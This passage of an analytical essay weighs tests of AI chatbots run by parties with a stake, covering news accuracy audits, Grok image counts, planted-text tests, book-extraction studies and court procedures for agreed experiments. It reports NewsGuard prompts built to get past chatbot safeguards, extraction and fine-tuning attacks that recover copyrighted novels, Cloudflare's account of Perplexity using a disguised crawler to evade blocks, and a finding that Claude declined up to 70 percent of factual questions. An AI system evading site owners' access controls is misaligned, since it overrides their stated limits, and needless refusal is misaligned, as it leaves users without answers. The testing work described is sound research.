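The finding that assistants had improved was also contrary to the broadcasters' interests. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237. This 14-point drop is too large to attribute to chance (the 95 percent interval is about 6 to 22 points), but its cause is less clear. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made the second result worse, but the second set of questions was probably easier. The share of answers with accuracy problems fell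 from 31 to 25 percent, entirely because of lower rates for Gemini and Copilot.

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for a way to repeat the research regularly, but there seems to have been no further round since. At an event in Geneva in July 2026, it called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the 45 percent figure alongside that call. The answers behind the figure were by then 13 months old, and the developers had replaced or updated the products many times, so the figure should no longer be used to describe what chatbots do now.

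### How the companies answered a similar test

NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, tested chatbots on foreign propaganda with NewsGuard in July 2026 and published the companies' responses. The test used 30 questions, one neutral and one leading for each of 15 false narratives. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

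NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a direct correction, analysed the claim accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. Google's spokesperson said its products had performed well but objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. He also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo, a search company, made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Anthropic said it welcomed independent feedback, Meta pointed to its safety training, and OpenAI referred to its published rules for model behaviour.

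Google is right that 30 questions built on propaganda can't give a failure rate for ordinary searches. But Google has the records to calculate that rate, and NPR's account of its reply doesn't include it. The objection about useful context is weaker. NPR describes a Meta AI answer that attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The answer's sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached, mentioned that official confirmation was missing.

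After NPR shared the failures, Google updated some of the answers, and Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had shared. These changes help people who ask those questions, but anyone who repeats the same 30 questions to test the products will now overestimate how much they have improved.

Unlike the EBU, NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. A search engine passed if even one relevant link on its first page did not uncritically repeat the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though this standard was lenient, since a user may click on a different link. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them. A publisher that wanted only bad news about AI would have had little reason to include this comparison.

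### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard's regular audits are harsher, because a third of their prompts imitate someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because propagandists do use chatbots this way. That justifies testing such prompts but not averaging the results with those from innocent questions, because the share of real users who are propagandists is unknown and surely far below a third.

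The choice of starting point also matters. In September 2025 NewsGuard announced that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims had nearly doubled in a year. The same figures could also have been reported under other headlines. The share of debunks for August can be found by subtracting the shares of false claims and non-answers from the total.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no real answer | Debunked it |
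|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 percent | 31 percent | 51 percent |
| December 2024 | 40 percent | 22 percent | 38 percent |
| August 2025 | 35 percent | 0 percent | 65 percent |

The August figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the December figures from its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The rate of false claims fell from December to the following August. It nearly doubled from August to August, but chatbots also debunked more claims over that period because they had stopped declining to answer. In the December edition, NewsGuard counted non-answers as failures. By that measure, the failure rate fell from 49 percent to 35 between the two Augusts.

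NewsGuard's reading has some merit, since a false answer can do more harm than no answer. If non-answers are excluded, the share of false answers rose from 26 percent to 35 percent, a real increase but far from a doubling.

The failure rates also vary widely between audits. NewsGuard's rose to 62 percent in December 2024 from 44 percent in the previous audit. Ten chatbots answering 30 prompts each give 300 answers, but these all concern the same ten false claims, and some claims are much easier to debunk than others. If the failure rate on a typical claim differs from the average by 25 percentage points (an invented figure), the average of ten claims has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Small changes between audits are therefore very weak evidence that the chatbots have improved or worsened.

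The latest rate on NewsGuard's public pages is "more than 28 percent", for January 2026. Its page for the May 2026 audit gives no rate, and readers have to submit their contact details to download the report. On the same page, NewsGuard invites readers to ask about working with the company.

NewsGuard's commercial interests are easier to see in how it presents results than in the results themselves. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, it says it reports averages rather than scores for individual chatbots because the problem affects the whole industry. This is also convenient for a company that wants those chatbots' developers as customers. Averages can hide large differences between chatbots. The Decoder reported that when NewsGuard did release individual scores, for its August 2025 audit, Claude had repeated false claims in 10 percent of answers and Perplexity in almost half. NewsGuard also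 sells a testing service that it says, in *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*, reduces failures "by two thirds or more", a claim that needs at least as much scrutiny as the failure rates.

Outsiders can only partly check the audits. NewsGuard offers researchers newer false claims and prompts to try, and warns that old ones will give different results once fact-checks have appeared online. The warning is reasonable, but a test with new claims can't confirm a rate NewsGuard published for old ones. The audits do have some independent support. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, audited some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

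The individual scores also show why a ranking from one test should not be applied to another. Gemini was second best in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, with false claims in 17 percent of answers, and Perplexity was among the weaker chatbots. The broadcasters, testing only about two months earlier, had found Perplexity best and Gemini worst. Both rankings may be accurate, because NewsGuard checked whether chatbots repeated false claims, while the broadcasters mostly found faulty sourcing. Gemini ranked first on factual accuracy in the broadcasters' own figures.

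### Counting Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that X sued, used a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January to estimate both the share and the total number that were sexualized. It classified the sample with the help of AI tools, then scaled the result up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in that period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the total to 190 a minute.

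If s of the n sampled images are sexualised and Grok made N images in all, the estimated total of sexualised images is N × s/n. The Decoder reproduces CCDH's table, in which 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 give an estimate of 3,002,712. Each sampled image represents about 231 images.

Because the random sample is so large, the 95 percent margin of error is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 31,000 images. A mistake in the total number of images would matter much more. If Grok had made 10 percent fewer images than that total, the estimate would be 300,000 too high, however carefully CCDH had sampled.

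The estimate for children is less reliable. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to more than 23,000 overall. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Misclassification is a bigger risk, because even a small error rate across a huge number of ordinary images can produce more false cases than there are real ones. If a program wrongly labelled one image in 400 this way, it would produce 50 false cases in 20,000, about half the number CCDH reported. To rule this out, a person would have to check each of the 101 images, which is manageable, and anyone assessing the figure should ask whether CCDH did so.

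The New York Times (2026), which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, made a separate count. It used one AI model to identify images containing women among 525,000 that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether those images were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The paper conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

That is 200,000 a day, compared with about 273,000 a day in CCDH's estimate, which also includes men and children. The results agree well, given that the two used different definitions and classifiers. X's lawsuit gave CCDH a motive to exaggerate, but a newspaper with no such dispute with X got a similar number. Neither count establishes how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. heise online's *Analyses* calls all of them "deepfakes", which cannot be established by classifying only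 what is visible in an image.

### Results from testers with less at stake

Several groups outside the broadcasting and fact-rating businesses provide a comparison for errors in news answers. The best known is the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the center's Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, and used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates of 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3.

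The Tow Center is part of a journalism school, which has its sympathies, but it was not pursuing a lawsuit or selling licences. Its researchers could also mark most answers right or wrong without much judgment. They found a higher error rate than the broadcasters found for sourcing, partly because identifying an article from an excerpt is a harder and less common task than answering a question about the news. More than half of Gemini's answers contained invented or broken links. The Tow Center's prompts did not tell Gemini to use a particular broadcaster, so its trouble with sources in early 2025 can't have come only from the EBU's instruction to do so.

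Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked Google's AI summaries claim by claim, and NPR reports that about one factual claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. The EBU's 31 percent is a share of answers rather than claims, and an answer can contain several claims. If each claim has an independent one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, 30 percent of answers with three claims will contain at least one unsupported claim, as will 45 percent of answers with five. The comparison is rough because the EBU counted only significant faults and tested other products, but the academic figure gives no reason to think that the broadcasters exaggerated.

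The closest comparison on accuracy is an earlier test by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT-4o correctly answered 78 percent of questions about the 2024 British election, and the other leading performer 83 percent. The remaining 17 to 22 percent of answers were false or only partly correct. A year later, the broadcasters found significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers. The interested group and the university produced very similar figures, although their criteria differed because the Oxford researchers included partly correct answers in theirs.

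More recent results look better for the chatbots. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots from four providers on 2,100 questions, 25 a day for each of six regions over 14 days, and reports accuracy of 89 to 97 percent with web search on. The products had a year to improve, but the type of question probably explains part of the gap. A question derived from one article usually has one correct answer, while a reply to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" can be faulty in many ways. The broadcasters' results show the same pattern, with significant issues other than sourcing in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 40 percent of answers about Orbán.

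Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* also reports mixed results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded the answers by hand. Many were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to the whole country. The broadcasters had complained of outdated information a year earlier, so publishers with a grievance do not seem to be the only ones who notice that fault. Full Fact makes its own fact-checking tools, which gives it some interest in finding errors, but it published its questions, model answers and full analysis, so an AI company can point to any answer it thinks Full Fact graded wrongly.

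## Which tests hold up even when the tester has a stake?

The broadcasters and fact-checkers had to decide which answers were misleading, so readers must trust their judgment. Other tests require much less trust, because the result would be very unlikely if the tester's claim were false.

Suppose the Saltmarsh Gazette suspects that a chatbot reads its subscriber pages without permission. The newspaper picks four words at random from a list of 7,776 and prints them on a subscriber page as the password to a competition, then asks the chatbot for the password. A chatbot that has never had access to the page has about one chance in 3.7 quadrillion of guessing it. A million attempts would raise that only to one in 3.7 billion. One success would therefore be convincing even if the Gazette hid all its failed attempts.

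That calculation rules out only luck. A subscriber may have posted the password on a public forum, where the chatbot could find it legitimately. The reliability of a test with planted text therefore depends on how well the tester guards against the chatbot getting the text some other way.

### Planted text

Reddit licenses its content to AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, and says it loses fees when others copy that content without a licence. In May 2024 it told Perplexity to stop using its content without one. By Reddit's account, Perplexity answered that it did not train AI models on Reddit content and would obey robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three firms that collect Google's search results in bulk: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

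Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a "test post" the company created that only Google's search engine could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post. Reddit concluded that Perplexity, one or more of the other firms, or both must have taken it from Google's results.

Perplexity said that it had not yet received the lawsuit but would fight for users' rights to public information, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Copyrighted Posts*. NDTV's *Why Reddit Filed Lawsuit Against Perplexity and Data Scrapers* reports that Perplexity called its approach responsible and principled, and that Denas Grybauskas of Oxylabs argued that no company should claim ownership of public data. In these replies, the companies defend copying public posts but don't dispute what happened to the test post. PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare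 documents stealth crawlers* contrasts the test with Perplexity's denial that it trains AI models, but both could be accurate because the test concerns retrieval. Perplexity could answer more directly by publishing its record of where it got the post.

Reddit has weaker evidence about who copied the post. Some other firm could have supplied Google's results. Figures that Reddit subpoenaed from Google show the three firms collecting about 3.1 billion results pages with Reddit content in 13 days of July 2025, and SerpApi listed Perplexity as a customer. This evidence makes Reddit's account plausible but doesn't show that the test post passed through any of the three firms.

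Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, ran a similar test. It sells tools that block unwanted bots, so it benefits if site owners believe that AI companies ignore requests to stay off their sites. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers, the programs it openly uses to fetch web pages.

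For *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare bought several new domains and set up websites that no search engine had indexed. It used robots.txt to tell all automated programs to keep out, and also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their content in detail.

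Cloudflare could also see the requests arriving at its sites. It reports that after it blocked the declared crawlers, requests came from a program that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and used addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked this program too, Perplexity's answers became less specific.

Cloudflare then repeated the test with ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. ChatGPT also stopped when robots.txt allowed it in but Cloudflare served it a block page. This comparison is valuable because a mistake in the set-up, such as a site that was public after all, could have made any chatbot appear to break the rules.

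The accusation started what Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) called a "full-on combat of words". Perplexity argued that fetching a page for a user who has just asked about it is different from crawling the web, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The first argument is a reasonable view of what the rules should be, and Cloudflare's test can't settle it because Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, as a user would.

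The second argument matters most for Cloudflare's claim about the number of requests. Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from a declared crawler. It identified the undeclared crawler's traffic using machine learning and network signals, and outsiders can't check how many of those requests really came from Perplexity. Even if the estimate is far too high, Perplexity still described sites it should not have been able to read.

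| Possible explanation | Reddit's test | Cloudflare's test |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the text in training | Ruled out, because the post was only hours old | Ruled out, because the sites were new |
| Another website had a copy | Ruled out if Reddit kept the post private | Ruled out if Cloudflare kept the sites private |
| The tester's question gave the text away | Open, because the complaint doesn't include the questions | Unlikely, because Cloudflare showed an example |
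| The text came from a search engine | This is Reddit's claim, but the supplier is uncertain | Ruled out if no search engine had indexed the sites |
| Perplexity opened the page because a user asked about it | Ruled out if only Google could reach the post | Open |

Outsiders can check Cloudflare's test more easily than Reddit's. Anyone can buy a new domain for a few dollars and ask a chatbot about it, but only Reddit can create a Reddit post that is visible to Google alone. Repeating Cloudflare's test now might still not confirm its result, because Cloudflare expected the behaviour to change once it published.

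### Books behind a paywall

Once a model has finished training, a publisher can't plant text in its training data. But the publisher may have books that were never freely available, and it knows when each one came out. The AI Disclosures Project used 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes mainly for programmers, to test whether OpenAI had trained on text behind the publisher's paywall (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*).

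Tim O'Reilly, one of the paper's three authors, is chief executive of O'Reilly Media, and the O'Reilly Foundation provided some of the funding. The paper discloses both facts. It also argues for licensing markets that would benefit publishers, and O'Reilly Media had no licensing agreement with OpenAI at the time.

The researchers gave each model a multiple-choice quiz. In each question, the model had to pick the original passage, about 120 words from a book, over three paraphrases written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked every question 24 times, once for each possible order of the four options, so that a model's tendency to choose "A" would not raise its score.

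A high score on the quiz does not prove that a model has seen a book. GPT-4o picked the original text 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, even when the books were published after its training data ended in October 2023. It was evidently good at telling human writing from a paraphrase. The researchers therefore checked whether it scored even higher on older books, which it could have seen.

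They measured this with the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests for model changes. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen older book has a higher quiz score than a randomly chosen newer one. The AUROC should be about 0.5 for a model that had seen none of the books. On the paywalled text, it was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended two years earlier.

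The 0.82 means that when each of the 19 older books was paired with each of the five newer ones, the older book had the higher score in about 78 of the 95 pairs. It does not mean that GPT-4o recognised 82 percent of the books. With only five newer books, the result is imprecise, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96.

A rival explanation is that books from different years differ in style. If writing from 2021 is easier to tell from a paraphrase than writing from 2024, GPT-4o could do better on older books without having seen any of them. The quiz reduces this risk by comparing each passage with paraphrases of itself, which keeps names and topics the same, but the risk remains because Claude might paraphrase older writing less convincingly.

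Rosenblat and colleagues made several checks:

- They gave the quiz to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff date, which scored only 0.56. An effect of style should have helped it too, though a small model may be worse at noticing style as well as at memorising books.
- They had two other models write new paraphrases for a sample of the passages. GPT-4o scored 0.85 and 0.81 with these, compared with 0.74 for Claude's paraphrases of the same passages, so its result doesn't depend on a quirk of Claude's writing.
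- They divided the books at false cutoff dates. Earlier dates gave scores of 0.53 to 0.58 for individual passages, while the true date gave 0.635. That is the pattern they expected, but the interval for the true date runs from 0.504 to 0.750, so the difference could be luck.

Some false dates after the true cutoff gave even higher scores. The researchers investigated and found that O'Reilly Media had released draft chapters of two of the five "unseen" books before October 2023. If GPT-4o trained on those chapters, counting the two books as unseen made the measured difference too small. But the early releases also leave only three newer books that GPT-4o definitely couldn't have trained on, which is very few for a claim about a company's training data.

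The researchers also shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" among the books. Only 1.4 percent of the shuffles gave a score of 0.82 or more. This is good evidence of a difference, but it leaves far more room for selection than a planted password does. The paper reports this calculation for all nine combinations of model and text, so readers can allow for the chance that one would stand out by luck. If all nine were independent and no model had seen any of the books, there would be a 12 percent chance of at least one result this striking.

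The study is weaker evidence that OpenAI got past a paywall. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the freely available parts of the books and 0.82 on the paywalled parts, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared passages just before and just after the end of each free preview. They treat the gap as descriptive only. They also found every book they tested in LibGen, a pirate library, and acknowledge that some text could have come from quotations online or from users' prompts. OpenAI could settle the question by searching its training data for the 34 books.

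### Whole novels from commercial models

A publisher's finding is more convincing when researchers who don't own the texts find something similar. Early in 2026, two academic groups reported recovering long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested named versions of four models in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered almost word for word.

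| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent |

The testers counted only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words, so coincidence isn't a serious explanation. They supplied none of the book's text apart from a short opening.

These figures come from the most successful run for each model, and the settings differed between models, so they don't rank the models fairly. The researchers mostly chose books that an openly available model was known to have memorised. For most of the 11 copyrighted books they tried, they recovered 10 percent or less. Claude also reproduced nearly all of a second copyrighted book, so the study firmly supports the existence claim, but it can't show how much of a typical book these models contain.

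Ahmed and colleagues told all four developers about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, and the researchers mention no reply from xAI. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot app, though the researchers don't claim their findings were the reason. In December they found that their method still worked on some of the systems.

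In 2023, OpenAI and Google both told the US Copyright Office that their models contain no copies of the training data. That may be defensible as a description of how models store information, because the weights are numbers rather than files of text. But it misleads readers who take it to mean that a model can't reproduce a book.

Some support for this conclusion comes from Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented the developers in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* but had no clients as of July 2026. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) accept that some models have memorised some copyrighted works. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. That would help developers whose safeguards work, but the admission about memorisation is against those developers' interests.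 The paper isn't fully independent confirmation, because Lemley's co-author, A. Feder Cooper, also worked on the Harry Potter study.

### The fine-tuning study and its critic

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) is the second study, on fine-tuning. One of its co-authors is Chakrabarty, the plaintiffs' expert who also co-wrote the paper on AI-written books. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books. They reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, with the longest unbroken passage exceeding 460 words.

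The 460-word match is much stronger evidence than the 85 to 90 percent figure, because no model produces 460 consecutive words of a novel by luck. The percentage combines all matches of five words or more from 100 outputs per excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that researchers normally require about 37 words, because a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could easily occur by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could produce some matches by rearranging words from the prompt. The researchers removed matches that repeated five consecutive words of the prompt, but this doesn't catch rearranged words.

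Cooper points to one result to show that the measure can be unreliable. GPT-4o scored 6.3 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* before fine-tuning and 19.4 percent after fine-tuning on machine-written stories that contained nothing from the novel, but the longest passage it reproduced was only 18 words. Liu and colleagues describe extraction under those conditions as minimal. It is hard to dismiss that 19.4 percent and still count similar percentages in other tests as memorised text.

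A revised version of the paper breaks down the matches by length. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one author's books and tested them on other authors' books, the average score was 48.5 percent. But 76.6 percent of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. If only runs of 50 or more words count, the models reproduced about 3 percent of each book on average.

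Some books were well above the average. In GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and more than 40 percent of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The claim that the models memorised long passages is therefore sound for several books, even though the headline percentage is not a good measure of how much they memorised.

A better control would have been to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. Any matches there would have to come from coincidence or the prompts. The revised paper reports far fewer matches in controls that compare the test books with unrelated ones. Those controls address coincidence, but not the words that the summaries supplied.

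Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost more than $11,000, and reassembling the short fragments would require a copy of the book. Both points weaken the paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace the originals.

Cooper also has a stake, having developed competing measures of memorisation. But anyone can check the main objections against the paper's published code and figures, and Cooper agrees that the long passages are genuine. Cooper published the criticism after people considering lawsuits asked about citing the study. Cooper argues that researchers in this field should at least disclose their funding and conflicts of interest.

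### What to look for in a conflicted auditor's test

- The result should be nearly impossible to get by luck. Ahmed and colleagues' 100-word minimum achieves this, but a five-word match does not.
- The disputed text should have as few routes into the answer as possible. Cloudflare's new websites closed off training and search engines, though not a visit at the user's request.
- The tester should run the same procedure where the failure should not appear. O'Reilly's newer books served this purpose, until two of the five turned out to have been partly available early.
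- At least one other product should take the same test. ChatGPT's refusal to read Cloudflare's sites makes a faulty set-up a less likely explanation for Perplexity's answers.
- The claim should go no further than the design allows. Reddit's post is good evidence that Perplexity obtained text from Google's results, but not that a particular firm supplied it.
- Someone with a different interest should be able to check the result. Cooper could separate the long passages from the short matches in the fine-tuning study because its authors had released their code.

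## What testing procedure could both sides accept?

An opponent is more likely to accept a test that it helped design or watched. English patent courts, research psychologists and some US judges already have ways to arrange this, and parts of each method would suit a dispute about a chatbot.

### Experiments in English patent cases

A patent case can depend on a physical fact, such as whether a rival's product has the property that the patent covers. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63A*, a party that wants to prove such a fact with an experiment made for the lawsuit has to follow a set procedure:

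1. The party sends its opponent a notice that states the facts it wants to establish and gives full particulars of the experiments.
2. Within 21 days, the opponent states whether it admits each fact. It may also ask to inspect a repetition of some or all of the experiments.
3. If the opponent doesn't admit a fact, the party must ask the court for permission to prove it by experiment.

In a 2024 case about electrical sockets, for example, the defendants measured how much of a plug's pin stayed outside several socket models. The claimant, Lufthansa's engineering company, accepted that the defendants could rely on the measurements, provided the court gave directions for repeating them.

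The opponent, its lawyers and its expert witness all attend when the first party repeats its experiment, according to the law firm DLA Piper, which says these sessions are stressful because experiments are unpredictable. The opponent may then run experiments in reply, which the first party can watch. A result that holds up has been reproduced in front of people with a motive to find fault with it.

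A party could still practise in private until it found an experiment that worked. *Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006) made that harder. Mayne wanted to invalidate a Debiopharm patent by showing that anyone who followed older published instructions would inevitably produce what the patent covered. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Disclosure relating to experiments*, Mr Justice Pumfrey held that Mayne also had to disclose the "work-up", the preliminary experiments behind the ones it relied on. Mayne had given up the legal privilege protecting those preliminary experiments when it served its notice.

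The reasoning applies closely to failed prompts. If the same procedure sometimes gives a different result, the first result wasn't inevitable, and a notice that describes only the successful run is misleading. Mellor (2026) explains the rule this way in *Merck Sharp & Dohme (UK) Limited v Halozyme, Inc*, but his judgment also shows how far judges have since narrowed it.

Halozyme, a biotechnology company, accuses Merck Sharp & Dohme (MSD) of using its patented type of enzyme in an injectable cancer drug. To prove infringement, Halozyme has to show that MSD's enzyme is at least 120 percent as active as an unmodified one. It disclosed five preliminary experiments and two others that used comparable methods but whose results it didn't rely on. MSD accused Halozyme of cherry-picking and also asked for documents about any other comparison enzymes it had tried to make. Mellor refused the request.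 Halozyme relied on only one comparison enzyme, and its lawyer had stated that it hadn't tested MSD's enzyme against any other. MSD had already declined to watch a repetition of the experiments.

Under this approach, the Saltmarsh Gazette would have to disclose every run that used a method comparable to the one in its notice, but it could keep unrelated tests private, such as those of a different chatbot. The word "comparable" is the weak point, because a party that tries 20 slightly different sets of prompts could describe them as 20 separate projects and disclose only one. NIPC Law's *Patents Court Practice* (2023) describes a 2023 case about how much force some equipment could resist, in which the judge favoured a broader duty that could include related experiments. Mellor preferred the narrower duty.

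An English court has already used the procedure for an AI system. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the two sides exchanged notices of experiments in December 2024, and Stability gave notice of further experiments in reply in March 2025. Court orders settled which versions of Stable Diffusion the trial would cover and how users accessed them. Getty also agreed not to rely on images from prompts that contained its trade marks. The parties still disagreed about whether ordinary users would ever see a watermark.

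The Unified Patent Court, which serves a group of EU countries, can order an experiment itself. A party that asks for one must describe it in detail, propose an expert to carry it out and disclose previous attempts, according to IPPT's *Rule 201*. But when a party runs its own experiment there, the other side doesn't seem to have an automatic right to have it repeated, according to Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP*. A procedure for chatbots should take the neutral expert from the European rule and the repetition from the English one.

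Many patent cases involve no experiments, because the parties disagree about what a patent means or what people in the field already knew. Even when an experiment would help, a party may avoid running one because it could fail in front of the opponent and would let the opponent examine its earlier attempts.

### Agreed tests in science and neutral experts in court

Scientists can't force a rival to attend an experiment, so both sides have to agree on one. In 2001 the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an "adversarial collaboration" about a common error of reasoning. In the best-known example, people read a description of a woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked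 about frequencies and worded the question clearly. Kahneman disagreed, and Mellers acted as arbiter.

The experiments didn't end the disagreement, and Hertwig and Kahneman each wrote their own interpretation of the results. The more lasting contribution was a set of rules for such projects. Each side should state in advance which results would change its mind, and the arbiter should record these statements. The arbiter should also control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other refuses. Participants should expect the first study to be inconclusive, because people who dislike a result usually think of a new objection to the method.

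Later projects had mixed success. In 2023 Kahneman, Mellers and Matthew Killingsworth resolved a conflict between two earlier studies of whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They found that it levelled off only among the least happy people. In 2025 a large consortium published tests of two rival theories of consciousness, carried out by laboratories committed to neither. The results contradicted predictions of both theories, but neither camp abandoned its theory.

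Adversarial collaborations are still rare. They take longer than ordinary studies, need the consent of people who may dislike each other, and can discredit a participant's favourite theory. A company in a lawsuit could lose more than a researcher would, but a judge can pressure it to take part.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a US federal judge appoint an expert, with or without the parties' agreement. The expert reports findings to both sides, and either can question the expert under oath. In civil cases, the judge decides how the parties share the fee. The parties can still call their own experts.

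Few judges use this power. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five federal judges had ever appointed such an expert, and roughly half of those had done so just once. Most judges thought that the experts could be helpful. Their reasons for not appointing one included a reluctance to interfere with the parties' presentation of the case, and they often recognised the need too late. Delay is a serious problem in AI cases because the developer may have retired the disputed version of a chatbot by the time a judge realises that the experts disagree about it.

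### What AI developers have opened up so far

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each had given the other API access with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on many tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors.

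The exchange showed that direct competitors can test each other and publish what they find. Anthropic's praise for o3 is more credible than the same praise from OpenAI would have been. But each company chose its own tests, which it had probably used while developing its own models, and neither was seeking damages from the other. Unlike a newspaper and a chatbot developer, they also shared an interest in looking responsible.

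The 5 million prompts and answers in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit over song lyrics, are a better example of evidence that opponents can share. The magistrate judge's March 2025 order, *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (Van Keulen, 2025), required Anthropic to keep each answer with its prompt and include conversations from before and after the lawsuit began. Anthropic could hand over a sample instead of searching the whole archive, but if it did, it could not later argue that the sample was unrepresentative. OpenAI and the news publishers have spent months fighting over whether their 20 million logs are representative.

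Van Keulen also found a compromise on privacy. Anthropic could replace its users' names with codes, as long as the codes stayed linked to the prompts and Anthropic kept the key. If a conversation turned out to be important, the publishers could then ask who had written it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic mark all the records as confidential, so the publishers could use them in the case but not release them freely.

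ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol* (2025) reports that the publishers had wanted 24.5 million records so that they could measure rare events more precisely. Half of the sample they received comes from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after. Anyone calculating a single rate for the whole period has to weight each half by the total number of conversations in its period, or the weeks before the lawsuit will probably count far too much.

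The sample could also contain the publishers' own test prompts, which was a more awkward problem. If it covered 1 percent of Anthropic's records for those months (the true share is secret), and the 4,659 tests the publishers had disclosed all fell in that period, it would include about 47 of them by chance. The two sides expected only about 300 relevant pairs altogether, so around one in six could come from someone trying to make Claude fail.

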